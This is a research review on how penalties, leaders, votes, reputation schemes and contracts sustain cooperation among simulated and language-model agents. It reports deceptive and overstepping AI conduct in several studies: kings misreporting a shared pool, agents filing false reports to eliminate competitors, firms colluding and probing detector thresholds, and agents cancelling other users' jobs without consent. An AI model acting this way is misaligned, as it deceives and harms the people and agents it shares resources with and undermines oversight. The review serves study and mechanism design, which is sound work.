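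Tamang and Bora ran 90 episodes, 30 with each number of enforcers, and reported success rates of 0, 7.4 and 26.7 percent. The 7.4 percent figure, for a single enforcer, cannot be right, because no whole number of successes in 30 episodes gives that rate. Their log of individual episodes shows one success with a single enforcer, or 3.3 percent.

| Enforcers | Successful runs | Runs in which an enforcer corrected the drone | Average length in steps |
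|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 169 |
| 1 | 1 of 30 | 4 | 205 |
| 2 | 8 of 30 | 19 | 559 |

A second enforcer probably helped. Successes rose from 1 to 8, and a gap at least that wide would arise by chance only about one time in forty. But the drones still failed in 22 of the 30 runs with two enforcers, and in 11 of those failures an enforcer had already corrected the idle drone. Even six cooperative drones may therefore be too few to guard the centre reliably. The experiment had no runs with six normal drones, which would have shown the best result that any number of enforcers could achieve.

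These drones do not weigh the risk of a penalty, so an enforcer has no effect until it finds the offender. In the five-player game, by contrast, one enforcer could keep four members cooperating fully without fining anyone.

### Agents that learned to punish

Other researchers have let agents discover punishment through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), five learners collected apples that regrow faster when more apples remain nearby. Any learner could fine another. The researchers made some learners "envious" by reducing their reward whenever others were ahead. At the setting that worked best, an envious learner lost 1.25 points for each point by which another learner led it.

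One envious learner in five was enough to make the apple harvest more sustainable. The envious learner had a motive to fine whoever was taking the most, and the others learned to take less. Envy did not help in a second game, where learners had to leave the apples to clean a polluted water supply. A likely reason is that a fined learner can easily take fewer apples, but a fine does little to show it that it should clean the water.

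In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) gave 12 learners a harder problem, with eight playing at a time. One of 24 types of berry was poisonous, but the poison took 100 steps to act, and learners without any rule never learned to avoid it. When a rule forbade eating it, a learner that broke the rule appeared in a different colour to the others. Punishing anyone took 20 points from the punisher and 35 from the target. If the target was a marked offender, the punisher received those 35 points and so gained 15 overall.

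The learners first stopped punishing unmarked players, then became better at catching offenders, and finally began to avoid the forbidden berry. Compliance had to come last because breaking the rule carried no risk until others could enforce it.

Adding a "silly" rule against a harmless berry sped up this process by giving the learners more offences to practise on. They ate less poison and, in the middle of training, earned more in total. The extra earnings did not last to the end, when the learners needed less practice. Some groups with only the useful rule later relapsed into punishing unmarked players, but no group with both rules did.

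*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) simulated five learners playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Depending on the version, players could punish their own partners, an outsider could punish either player, or both kinds of punishment were possible. A punisher lost 10 points for each punishment. When punishers got back 7 points for punishing a defector, the learners never learned to punish and cooperation failed. When they got back 12, every version reached high cooperation. A good reputation did not make up for the net loss of 3 points, even when learners could use reputations to choose their partners.

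Punishment by outsiders produced more cooperation than punishment by partners, but less total reward, because outsiders kept punishing some cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation rose so quickly that the outsiders met too few defectors to learn whom to punish. If so, an AI enforcer trained in a mostly cooperative population could be poor at recognizing defectors, and its training might need to include staged defections.

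None of these studies shows a few agents becoming specialist enforcers on their own. Köster and colleagues reported only totals for the whole group, which could hide a few very active punishers. Dasgupta and Musolesi drew the outsiders at random for each interaction, so no learner could take over the role. The lone enforcer in the apple game was a specialist only because Hughes and colleagues had made it envious.

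More recent work has refined how agents punish but still tends to have many of them do it. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), learners punish worse offences more severely and punish an offender less often if earlier punishments have not changed its behaviour. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) assigned strategies to language-model agents that could order cheap or expensive meals at the group's expense. Without stated penalties, defectors took over by the second round of selection. With a penalty of 6 for the offender and a loss of 1 for the punisher, a strategy of cooperating and punishing took over instead, so every agent became an enforcer.

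### What determines the number

Each drone enforcer could detect trouble within 10 units on a map 120 units wide, so at any moment it covered about 2 percent of the area. Doubling that radius would let one enforcer cover as much ground as four. A software enforcer that can read every transaction has no such limit, though it may still misjudge what it reads. *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation* (Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer, 2026) models a government that pays bonuses to cooperators but sometimes misidentifies them. The bonus needed depends on how accurately the government identifies cooperators. Mistakes make perfect cooperation impossible, and they also weaken fines.

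An enforcer's position also affects its reach. Fu and colleagues mostly placed their bots at random among players with equal numbers of neighbours, which rules out any advantage from a central position. In *Facilitating cooperation in human-agent hybrid populations through autonomous agents*, Guo, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that agents with many connections were particularly influential. In some games, a minority of such programmed agents could bring about full cooperation. The three macaque males had a similar advantage because they could walk to any fight in the compound.

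Larger penalties can replace some enforcers. In a public goods model by Kaiping, Sluckin and Cox (2015), in *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games*, free riding stops paying once punishers exceed this share of the group:

minimum share of punishers = contribution / fine

With a contribution of 1 and a fine of 16, the minimum share of punishers is one sixteenth, so a single punisher is enough for a group of ten. But that punisher loses 4.5 points a round if the other nine all free ride. Second-order free riders, who contribute but don't punish, do better than punishers, and punishers die out in a single well-mixed population where agents rarely change strategy at random. A developer can avoid this by making the punisher role permanent, as Fu and colleagues did with their bots.

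Kaiping's punisher can fine all nine free riders at once. An enforcer that can issue only a limited number of fines can maintain cooperation but may be unable to start it, so the number of enforcers needed also depends on how many members already cooperate. *Punishment in bipartite societies* (2026) found a similar threshold in a well-mixed population, where a low starting level of cooperation requires stronger punishment or a more valuable public good.

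A developer could therefore start a population with many enforcers and retire most of them once cooperation takes hold, but free riding could return as enforcement fades. *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025) presents a model in which enforcement responds to the level of cooperation. The model can settle at full cooperation or full defection, but it can also cycle, with both cooperation and enforcement rising and falling. Dasgupta and Musolesi saw small cycles of this kind among learners that punished their own partners. As cooperation rose, the learners had fewer chances to gain by punishing, so they punished less, and some then went back to defecting.

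## Language-model agents sharing a fishery: rulers, elected leaders and votes to sanction

Most of the simulated players so far followed fixed strategies or learned by trial and reward. Language-model agents can also discuss a rule, lie about how much of a shared resource is left, and vote on whom to penalize. Researchers can therefore use them to compare kinds of authority as well as numbers of enforcers. Several research groups have done this with a simulated fishery governed by a ruler, an elected leader or a majority vote.

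### How the fishery works

A fishery is a common-pool resource, a shared stock that regrows but collapses if its users take too much. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced the simulation that later researchers adapted. Five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit:

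next month's stock = the smaller of 100 and 2 × (stock − total catch)

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. A run lasts 12 months at most.

The agents can take 10 tons each from a full lake every month, because the 50 tons left will double back to 100. If they take 12 each instead, the first month's catch of 60 leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80. The second leaves 20, which grow to 40, too few for a third catch of 60. The incentive is the same as in the public goods game, because an agent keeps any extra ton it catches, while all five share the loss of the two tons it would have become.

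Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in this fishery and in two equivalent games about grazing and pollution. The best, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for 12 months in 8 of 15 runs, while most of the others exhausted it within a month or two. Groups lasted about four months longer on average when the researchers told each agent how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink. Many of the early collapses therefore seem to have come from misjudging the limit, and giving agents that information would help more than adding an enforcer.

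The researchers also added a newcomer, told to maximize its own profit, to groups of four GPT-4o agents. Each group had already had three months to settle on a way of sharing. The number of runs in which the fishery survived fell from 8 to 5 out of 15, which could be chance, but the average agent's total catch fell by almost half. Agents in this version could restrain one another only by talking. In one run, the newcomer overfished at first and then cut back after the others talked to it.

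### Bosses and kings

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent more power than the other three. The agents share a pool of $120. After they take from it each round, the remainder doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves. Taking $3 therefore earns an agent $1 and lowers each agent's share of the remainder, including its own, by 75 cents.

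The game has four versions. In the equal version, all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In the boss version, three workers choose first, and the boss sees their choices before taking up to $30. In the third version, a king also moves last but can take everything that remains. In the fourth version, the king also announces the size of the pool to the three peasants, who cannot see the true figure.

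Borah ran each version five times with each of 11 models. The table shows how many runs lasted all 12 rounds for the six models in the main comparison.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
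| Total of 30 | 27 | 14 | 7 | 4 |

Across all 11 models, the survival rate was 34.5 percent lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7 percent lower with a king, and 87.3 percent lower with a king who could misreport. Most of these models are much less capable than those in use in late 2026, so the differences between these setups matter more than the rates themselves.

Many kings emptied the pool almost immediately. One GPT-4o-mini king decided to take $72 of the $78 the peasants had left, which would leave too little for the pool to regrow. GPT-4o kings usually took about $15 a round until the last round, when they took about $75 and wrote that the pool's future no longer mattered. Their earlier restraint had protected their own future earnings, and the peasants benefited as a side effect.

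In an earlier experiment, 19 people playing as king took $18.16 on average, close to the $17.40 that GPT-4o kings took in their first round. But the people played only one round and had no future stock to protect, so they had less reason than the models to hold back.

Kings that could misreport the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds. Five of the six models usually announced too low a figure, which encourages peasants to take less and leaves more for the king. The pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average, compared with 4.5 under kings that could not misreport, though this difference could be due to chance. Kings that could misreport took an average of 65 percent of what the peasants left, compared with 56 percent for kings that could not. In a separate test, o4-mini identified every false announcement, but the peasants had no way to penalize a lying king, and all five of its groups with a misreporting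 king collapsed.

The agents do not seem to have been acting out a stereotype of kings. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels in tests of two models, GPT-4o still preserved the pool and GPT-4o-mini still emptied it.

### Power without the job of policing

Borah's game has no policing, so its results are not evidence against policing by a few. Unlike the macaque males, who used their power to stop fights between others, a king has only the power to take more from the pool than anyone else. It cannot fine a peasant or block an excessive catch, and its instructions do not include protecting the pool.

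The results show that a shared resource can run out sooner when a developer gives one agent unlimited access to it and expects that agent to look after the group. The pool lasted an average of 4.5 rounds under a king, who had unlimited access, and 8.2 under a boss, whose access was limited. The boss's group lasted longer in 22 of 30 matched pairs of runs.

Under the limit, GPT-5 bosses took about $30, the most they could, in every round. The pool survived because the workers held back, taking only about $9 each, which kept the total just below the $60 that a full pool can replace. Without the limit, GPT-5 kings destroyed the pool in about four rounds.

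Borah likens the limit to graduated sanctions, penalties that grow with the offence, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom associated with long-lasting commons. Unlike a penalty, the limit makes the largest abuses impossible, so nobody has to detect or punish them.

### Elected leaders who can only persuade

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to the fishery. In the standard version, eight agents play up to six cycles. At the start of each cycle, four candidates write plans for managing the fish, and the other four agents vote. The candidate with the most votes wins, and its plan guides the agents when they choose their catches.

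Only the leader sees how much each agent took in that cycle. It opens the discussion and reports to the group, and it can lie in its report. Unlike the elected monitors in Uganda, it cannot punish anyone. Every agent still chooses its own catch in private.

The researchers gave the candidates different attitudes. Altruistic candidates put the group's catch above their own, and prosocial ones give the group great weight but also consider themselves. Individualistic candidates mainly aim for a large catch for themselves, while competitive ones also aim for the others to do badly. Voters have no assigned attitude.

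Across three models, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 percent more fish in total than groups without leaders and survived 128.6 percent longer. On average, they also caught 16.7 percent more fish than groups with a permanent, unelected leader and survived 35.5 percent longer. The table shows the results for GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful.

| Leader | Total catch | Cycles survived | Runs that lasted six cycles |
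|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0 of 10 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 19 of 30 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 9 of 10 |
| Permanent, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 8 of 10 |
| Permanent, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 4 of 10 |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0 of 10 |

The permanent prosocial leader did better than elected leaders. The catch averaged 167 across all four permanent leaders, below the 179 under elections, but 189 when the competitive leader is excluded. For this model, elections therefore did better than permanent leaders on average only because they avoided the worst leader. That protection is still useful if nobody knows in advance which agent can be trusted. Voters strongly favoured altruistic and prosocial candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes.

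The comparison with leaderless groups is less conclusive, because some of the improvement may come from a different mix of agents. Half the agents in an election group are candidates with assigned attitudes, including some altruists that take very little fish, whereas leaderless groups contain only neutral agents. Groups with a permanent leader are better evidence that leadership matters, because they add only one agent with an assigned attitude. In a larger test with GPT-4.1, all groups of 20 agents with one permanent prosocial leader lasted all six cycles, while no group of 20 without a leader got past the first.

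Persuasion did not restrain everyone. With eight agents and average regrowth, a full lake can sustain a catch of 6.25 per agent per cycle. In groups with one candidate of each attitude, the competitive candidate took 11.5 per cycle on average, while the altruistic and prosocial ones took about 4.7. Many of these groups survived because others took less than their share. A leader with the power to fine could have penalized overfishing instead of only reporting the catch data.

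Elections also gave less protection when most candidates were selfish and agents could deceive. With four candidates (two individualistic, one competitive and one prosocial), GPT-4o groups lasted six cycles in 5 of 10 runs when agents were told to be truthful and in 1 of 10 when they could deceive. In groups with one candidate of each attitude, allowing deception made little difference. Voters can only choose from the available candidates, and they get much of their information about the fishery from the current leader.

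### Returning the offender's catch by majority vote

*Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026) tests penalties decided by the whole group. A single greedy outsider emptied the stock within two or three rounds, and social pressure failed to stop it. Letting a majority vote return an offender's catch to the pool immediately improved outcomes by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families. Expelling the outsider or delaying the return of its catch worked less well.

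The fishery's arithmetic suggests why. If four members take 10 tons each from a full 100-ton lake and an outsider takes 50, only 10 tons remain to regrow.

| Response | Stock at the start of the next month |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Expel the outsider, which keeps its catch | 20 |
| Return the 50 tons after the fish regrow | 70 |
| Return the 50 tons before the fish regrow | 100 |

Expulsion prevents the outsider from overfishing again but does not restock the depleted lake. The four remaining members would have to stop fishing for three months to let it refill. If they kept taking 10 tons each, they would eventually catch all the remaining fish themselves. If the outsider had taken 60 tons in the first month, no fish would be left to reproduce, and expelling it could not restore the stock.

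Returning the catch also removes the profit from overfishing. An expelled outsider leaves with 50 tons, five times a member's monthly share, while an outsider that loses its catch gains nothing. But an outsider that loses its catch stays in the group and can try to overfish again, so the majority must be ready to vote every month. A group could use both penalties, returning the catch first and expelling an agent that keeps offending.

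The experiment used eight runs per condition, which is enough to detect an effect this large but too few to estimate how often rare failures occur. Even eight successes in eight runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31 percent.

Two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. This approach requires an outsider that responds to what others say, as the newcomer did in the run that Piatti and colleagues describe. Confiscation works even if the outsider doesn't listen, as long as the system lets the group seize the outsider's catch.

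A vote may also avoid some of the mistakes of peer punishment. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, peer sanctions failed to raise cooperation. Agents often fined the wrong members, and some targeted the most conspicuous contributor from the start. Calling the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction" made no difference. Under majority rule, one agent's mistaken accusation has no effect unless enough others agree. But agents running the same model may all make the same mistake, and the majority would then vote to punish the wrong member.

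In this arrangement, the majority decides whom to penalize and the software carries out the decision, so it differs from policing by a few. It is more like the honeybee colony than the macaque group, because enforcement would continue without any single member.

### When agents write binding laws

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, goes further and lets agents write their own rules. Five agents propose laws as short computer programs that can limit catches, fine members, redistribute savings or remove someone from the group. The system tests each proposal and shows voters its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round, so the agents need no enforcer.

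Each agent needs seven units of fish a round, or 35 for the whole group, and starves if its catch and savings fall short. Rehm compared three fisheries, using 40 runs for each condition. A full lake can supply 50 units a round in the abundant fishery, 32.5 in the tight one and 28 in the scarce one. Agents in the tight fishery must therefore save during the early rounds, and the scarce fishery can't feed everyone without outside reserves. A run succeeds if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves, even if the group has removed a member.

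| Fishery and form of government | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Abundant, no laws | 21 |
| Abundant, laws by majority vote | 30 |
| Tight, no laws | 2 |
| Tight, laws by majority vote | 2 |
| Scarce, no laws | 0 |
| Scarce, laws by majority vote | 1 |
| Scarce, one agent can enact laws alone | 6 |
| Scarce, majority vote and a treasury of 100 units | 11 |

The benefit of laws in the abundant fishery is uncertain because it is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the scarce fishery, giving one agent the power to enact laws may have helped a little, but the difference between 1 and 6 successes could be due to chance. Reserves helped more. In 10 of the 11 successful runs with a treasury, all five agents survived and nobody had to leave.

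Without reserves, a group in the scarce fishery has to reduce the number of agents it feeds. Agents often proposed laws to remove someone but rarely passed them. When the preview named the agent who would be removed, 1.6 percent of such laws passed, compared with 35.4 percent of laws that limited catches. Rehm then varied when one of these laws took effect. The law won 8 percent of votes when the preview named an agent who would be removed immediately, and 55 percent when the removal would happen only in a future crisis.

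This suggests that agents should agree on sanctions before anyone has broken a rule, while the law does not yet target a particular agent. But Rehm's agents were choosing whom to sacrifice because food was short, and the victim might have done nothing wrong. They might be more willing to expel an agent that had emptied the lake.

Early removals also seemed to work better than late ones. All seven runs where the first removal came in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six where it came in the second half of the game. As in the example of the greedy outsider, removing an agent does not bring back the fish already taken. Rehm cautions that the early groups may have been healthier to begin with.

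### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

A developer might avoid the need for policing by having one agent act for everybody. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared this arrangement with teams in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can message one another. The four tasks involve sharing things other than a fishery: researchers share a budget for running AI models, programmers a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients a clinic's calendar, and groups of people a food order or a booking.

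The table shows results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on three of the tasks. The first two rows give the share of the best achievable value. The clinic row gives the share of urgent cases in which the patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who had to move.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
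|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the food orders and bookings, a single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did.

Cheating does not explain most of the gap. In the computing task, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of 16. Agents running GPT and Qwen models, by contrast, cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, but the users whose jobs were cancelled had broken no rule. Like Borah's kings, these agents could override others, but policing them was not their job.

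Using a single agent removes conflicts between agents, but the users then depend on that agent to weigh their interests fairly. Fairness was easier in these tasks than in Borah's game because the single agent had no stake of its own in the resource.

Paliskara and colleagues also added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In the computing task, every kind of lead improved the results, including leads that could only give advice. Teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent when the lead had instructions to rank jobs by value.

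In the hardest version of the code queue, however, adding a lead without guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's score from 65 to 38 percent of the best possible result. The score rose to 95 percent when the lead and the other agents knew the release manager's priorities and the lead dropped the least important change. Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities but had no lead reached 97 percent, so knowing the priorities seems to have mattered more than having a lead.

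A lead did not help with the shared orders and bookings either. Agents often completed a purchase before reading messages from the others. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and let only a lead complete the purchase, agents honoured the request in 47 percent of them, about the same as the 46 percent in a plain rerun. When the software instead blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages, the figure rose to 73 percent.

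## Penalty rules designed to resist exploitation by the agents they govern

The fishery votes worked in a game where agents could see each other's catches. Where violations are harder to spot, an enforcer may rely on agents to report one another, and agents that compete for the same customers have a reason to lie. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that some language-model agents make false reports for this reason, and designed penalty rules to limit the damage.

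### Reporting competitors to get rid of them

Ye and Steinhardt built three simulations, each lasting up to 15 rounds. In a marketing simulation, 16 to 64 agents advertise products on a social network, and 64 simulated users each vote for their favourite post. In a chatbot simulation, pairs of agents answer the same request, and five simulated users pick the better answer. In a fishery simulation, 4 to 20 agents share a lake of 3,000 fish, and each can catch up to 100 fish a round. Each simulation has a set of written rules, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and any agent can report another to the platform for breaking them. An agent that the platform removes earns nothing from then on. The other agents can see which agent was removed but not which one reported it.

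Half the agents in each population were bad actors, which Ye and Steinhardt created in two ways. They trained some on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the simulations. They told others to win at all costs, and in some versions they also hinted at using reports against competitors or explicitly told the agents to do so.

In the simplest scheme, called Naive, the platform removes every agent that anyone reports. The agents trained on bad advice and code filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot simulations, although nobody had suggested doing so. One reported a competitor because the competitor's post about a speaker might take customers away. The platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones, so the scheme did little to enforce the rules.

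In the fishery, the same bad agents mostly told the truth. A fisher gains most from removing whoever takes the most fish, so accurate reports served their own interests, whereas an advertiser benefits from the removal of any competitor. Agents told to win at all costs didn't target only the heaviest fishers, and they reported so many others that most agents were gone within three rounds.

### Checking reports and remembering who was wrong

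One remedy is to check each report before acting on it. In the Checked scheme, a small language model reads the accused agent's last three rounds of activity, and the platform removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation. But a false accuser loses nothing when the model rejects its report, and it can try again in the next round. The platform also has to pay for every check.

The Backfire scheme removes the accuser if the check fails. This deters false reports, but it punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a deliberate lie.

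Ye and Steinhardt's remedy is to keep a score of each agent's reliability and give less weight to reports from unreliable agents. In their RepVote scheme, the score is

reputation = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + false reports)

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score, and checks the accused only when that score reaches 2/3. After the check, the platform resets the score and updates the reputation of every agent that contributed to it.

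RepVote has a loophole, because an agent can earn the right to lie by telling the truth. If it files two valid reports for every false one, its reputation never settles below 2/3. The EscRepVote scheme closes this loophole by making each false report weigh more than the last:

reputation = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + number of false reports))

Under EscRepVote, an agent's first false report adds 3 to the fraction's denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. To stay at 2/3, the agent needs 6 valid reports to offset one false report, 18 to offset two and 36 to offset three. Out of 300 reports, it could file only 9 false ones without falling below 2/3, compared with 100 under RepVote.

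### How a false accuser loses influence

Suppose one agent reports the same innocent competitor every round, nobody else reports that competitor, and each failed check counts as one false report.

| Failed checks so far | Reputation under RepVote | Reputation under EscRepVote | Reports needed for the next check under EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 |
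| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 7 |

Over 14 rounds, the accuser triggers 14 checks under Checked, six under RepVote and four under EscRepVote. Fewer checks save money and protect the victim, since each check is another chance for the model to uphold a false report. If the model wrongly upholds one false report in ten, independently each time, the accuser has a 77 percent chance of getting its competitor removed under Checked and 34 percent under EscRepVote.

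Under the escalating penalty, any agent that keeps making mistakes eventually loses its influence, however rare the mistakes are. A 15-round simulation is too short to reveal this drawback. By the formula, an honest agent that is right 95 percent of the time has a reputation of 0.84 after 20 reports but falls below 2/3 by its 120th. A platform that runs for months would probably have to let old mistakes expire, which would give patient liars back some of their influence.

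### Results against the simpler schemes

Ye and Steinhardt tested each scheme in 12 settings, pairing each of the three simulations with four kinds of bad actor. Their score measures how well a scheme removes agents that break the rules while keeping those that don't. Removing agents at random scores 1, and higher is better. The table summarizes their results and gives each scheme's amount of checking relative to Checked.

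| Scheme | Average score | Lowest score | Highest score | Average amount of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.36 | 0.74 | 3.14 | none |
| Checked | 2.17 | 0.92 | 5.07 | 1.00 |
| Backfire | 3.03 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 0.95 |
| RepVote | 2.58 | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1.03 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 1.77 | 4.47 | 0.99 |

EscRepVote was the most dependable. It came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77, whereas Backfire once did worse than random removal. But Backfire had the highest average, because it did very well when bad actors had a hint or instruction to misuse reports. Backfire soon removes agents that lie constantly, while EscRepVote only stops counting their reports and relies on other agents to report their violations. In the six settings without such prompting, EscRepVote averaged 3.12 and Backfire 2.35. A developer who doesn't know what kind of bad actor to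 expect therefore has good reason to prefer EscRepVote.

EscRepVote did not save much money overall. It used less checking than Checked in eight settings and more in four, ranging from 63 to 171 percent of the amount Checked used.

Small differences between the schemes' scores mean little, because each score averages eight runs. When Ye and Steinhardt tested different penalty sizes with four runs each, scores varied without a clear pattern. The model that labeled which agents had really broken the rules was also imperfect. It agreed with a more expensive model on 81 to 89 percent of agents, and its errors were mostly missed violations.

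The tests also leave out some obvious attacks. A few bad agents asked others to join them in reporting a competitor, but the mathematical analysis covers only a single accuser acting alone. Four accusers with reputations of 0.17 can still trigger a check together. A clever agent might also write posts that fool the checking model. Every scheme assumes that the platform is honest, but a dishonest host could uphold false reports on purpose.

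### A published ladder of sanctions

An enforcer does not need reports when violations show up in public data. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used such data to police collusion between two firms run by language-model agents. Each firm decides every round how much to make of two products, and a product's price falls as more of it reaches the market. If each firm leaves one product to the other, both can keep output low and prices high. Earlier research found that such agents divide the market this way even when they cannot talk to each other.

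The experiment compared three regimes. In the ungoverned regime, the firms maximized profit. In the constitutional regime, their instructions added a written ban on collusion and on dividing the market, with no penalty for breaking it. In the institutional regime, a program enforced a governance graph, a published list of the states a firm can be in and the rules for moving between them.

A firm begins as Active and can move to Warning, then Fined, then Suspended. Fines take 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm cannot produce for several rounds. Warnings and suspensions expire, and a firm that competes properly for two consecutive rounds can earn a credit that reduces its fine. The detector uses fixed thresholds for quantities and market shares, and the enforcing program can make only the moves listed in the graph. Every round, both firms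 receive a notice of their own status and the other's.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed the sanctions around the same rule as the fine in the five-player game: the sanction multiplied by its probability should at least equal the extra profit from colluding.

They ran each regime 90 times, using three models in six pairings, and graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

| Measure | Ungoverned | Written ban | Governance graph |
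|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of collusion | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban made little difference, and two firms running GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The governance graph reduced collusion in all six pairings.

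It did so through frequent enforcement. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and stepped in at least once in 81 of the 90 runs. The threat of penalties had been enough in the five-player game, but it was not enough here because these firms kept testing the limits or failed to work out what behavior would pass the detector. The institution refused 244 requests for suspension, its harshest penalty, because the evidence had not lasted long enough.

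Some of the improvement may have come from advice instead of penalties. The notices included instructions to spread production across both products and a count of each firm's progress towards relief, which is more specific than the written ban. Sending the same notices without fines would separate the two effects. The detector also relied on much the same patterns that the researchers used to grade collusion, so a firm could lower its grade by learning to stay under the thresholds. Lower profits are weak evidence that customers benefited, because fines reduce profits too. Detection was also easier with only two firms than it would be in a market with many.

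### Contracts and mediators

Punishment is one way to make cooperation worthwhile, and *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several others. Six language models, each instructed to maximize its own points, played four games in which each player does better by defecting, either whatever the others do or once it has ruled out their irrational choices. On the paper's scale, 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 the result when everyone cooperates.

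| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with the partner's past choices | 0.32 |
| Reputation, with the choices of the partner's past partners too | 0.23 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the two most successful arrangements work. In the version used here, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

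A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates their choice to it. Suppose it commits to cooperating if both players delegate and defecting if only one does. A player whose partner has delegated then gets 2 points by delegating and at most 1 by refusing. Delegating also protects a player from being exploited, because the mediator never cooperates with someone who did not delegate.

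A contract changes the payoffs. If both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the other 2 points, a lone defector ends with 1 point and its victim with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The payment works like a fine, except that the players agree to it beforehand and the victim receives it. Contracts still need a way to force the defector to pay, just as mediation requires that players can't take back a choice once they have delegated it.

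The agents wrote the contracts and mediators' rules themselves and voted on which to use. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. But contracts benefited some agents more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had an average payoff of 1.14, higher than the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56.

In theory, all these arrangements can support full cooperation, so the gaps reflect how well the models used them. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that a contract makes the payoff of each choice explicit, whereas an agent has to interpret a reputation before acting on it. He cautions that the study tested only one or two versions of each arrangement. The versions with reputation lacked a shared rule for judging a partner's record, which EscRepVote's formula provides.

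In a simulation where better-performing models became more common, the scores for repeated play, mediation and contracts all rose above 0.99, while the score without any arrangement fell to 0.02. But an agreement that helps its members can hurt everyone else. The two colluding firms would have signed a contract that penalized competition, so an enforcer might still have to decide which contracts to allow.

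### Agents that can be copied, renamed or split

Unlike a macaque, a software agent can in effect rejoin its group as a different individual, which weakens every penalty that depends on an agent's record. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) reviewed measures people use against collusion, such as fines, bans from public contracts and rewards for whistleblowers, and asked which would work on AI agents. They point out that a developer can copy an agent, alter it slightly or restart it at almost no cost. If a platform bans one model, its developer might change 1 percent of the parameters and register the result as a new model. No accepted standard exists for deciding when a changed agent counts as a new one.

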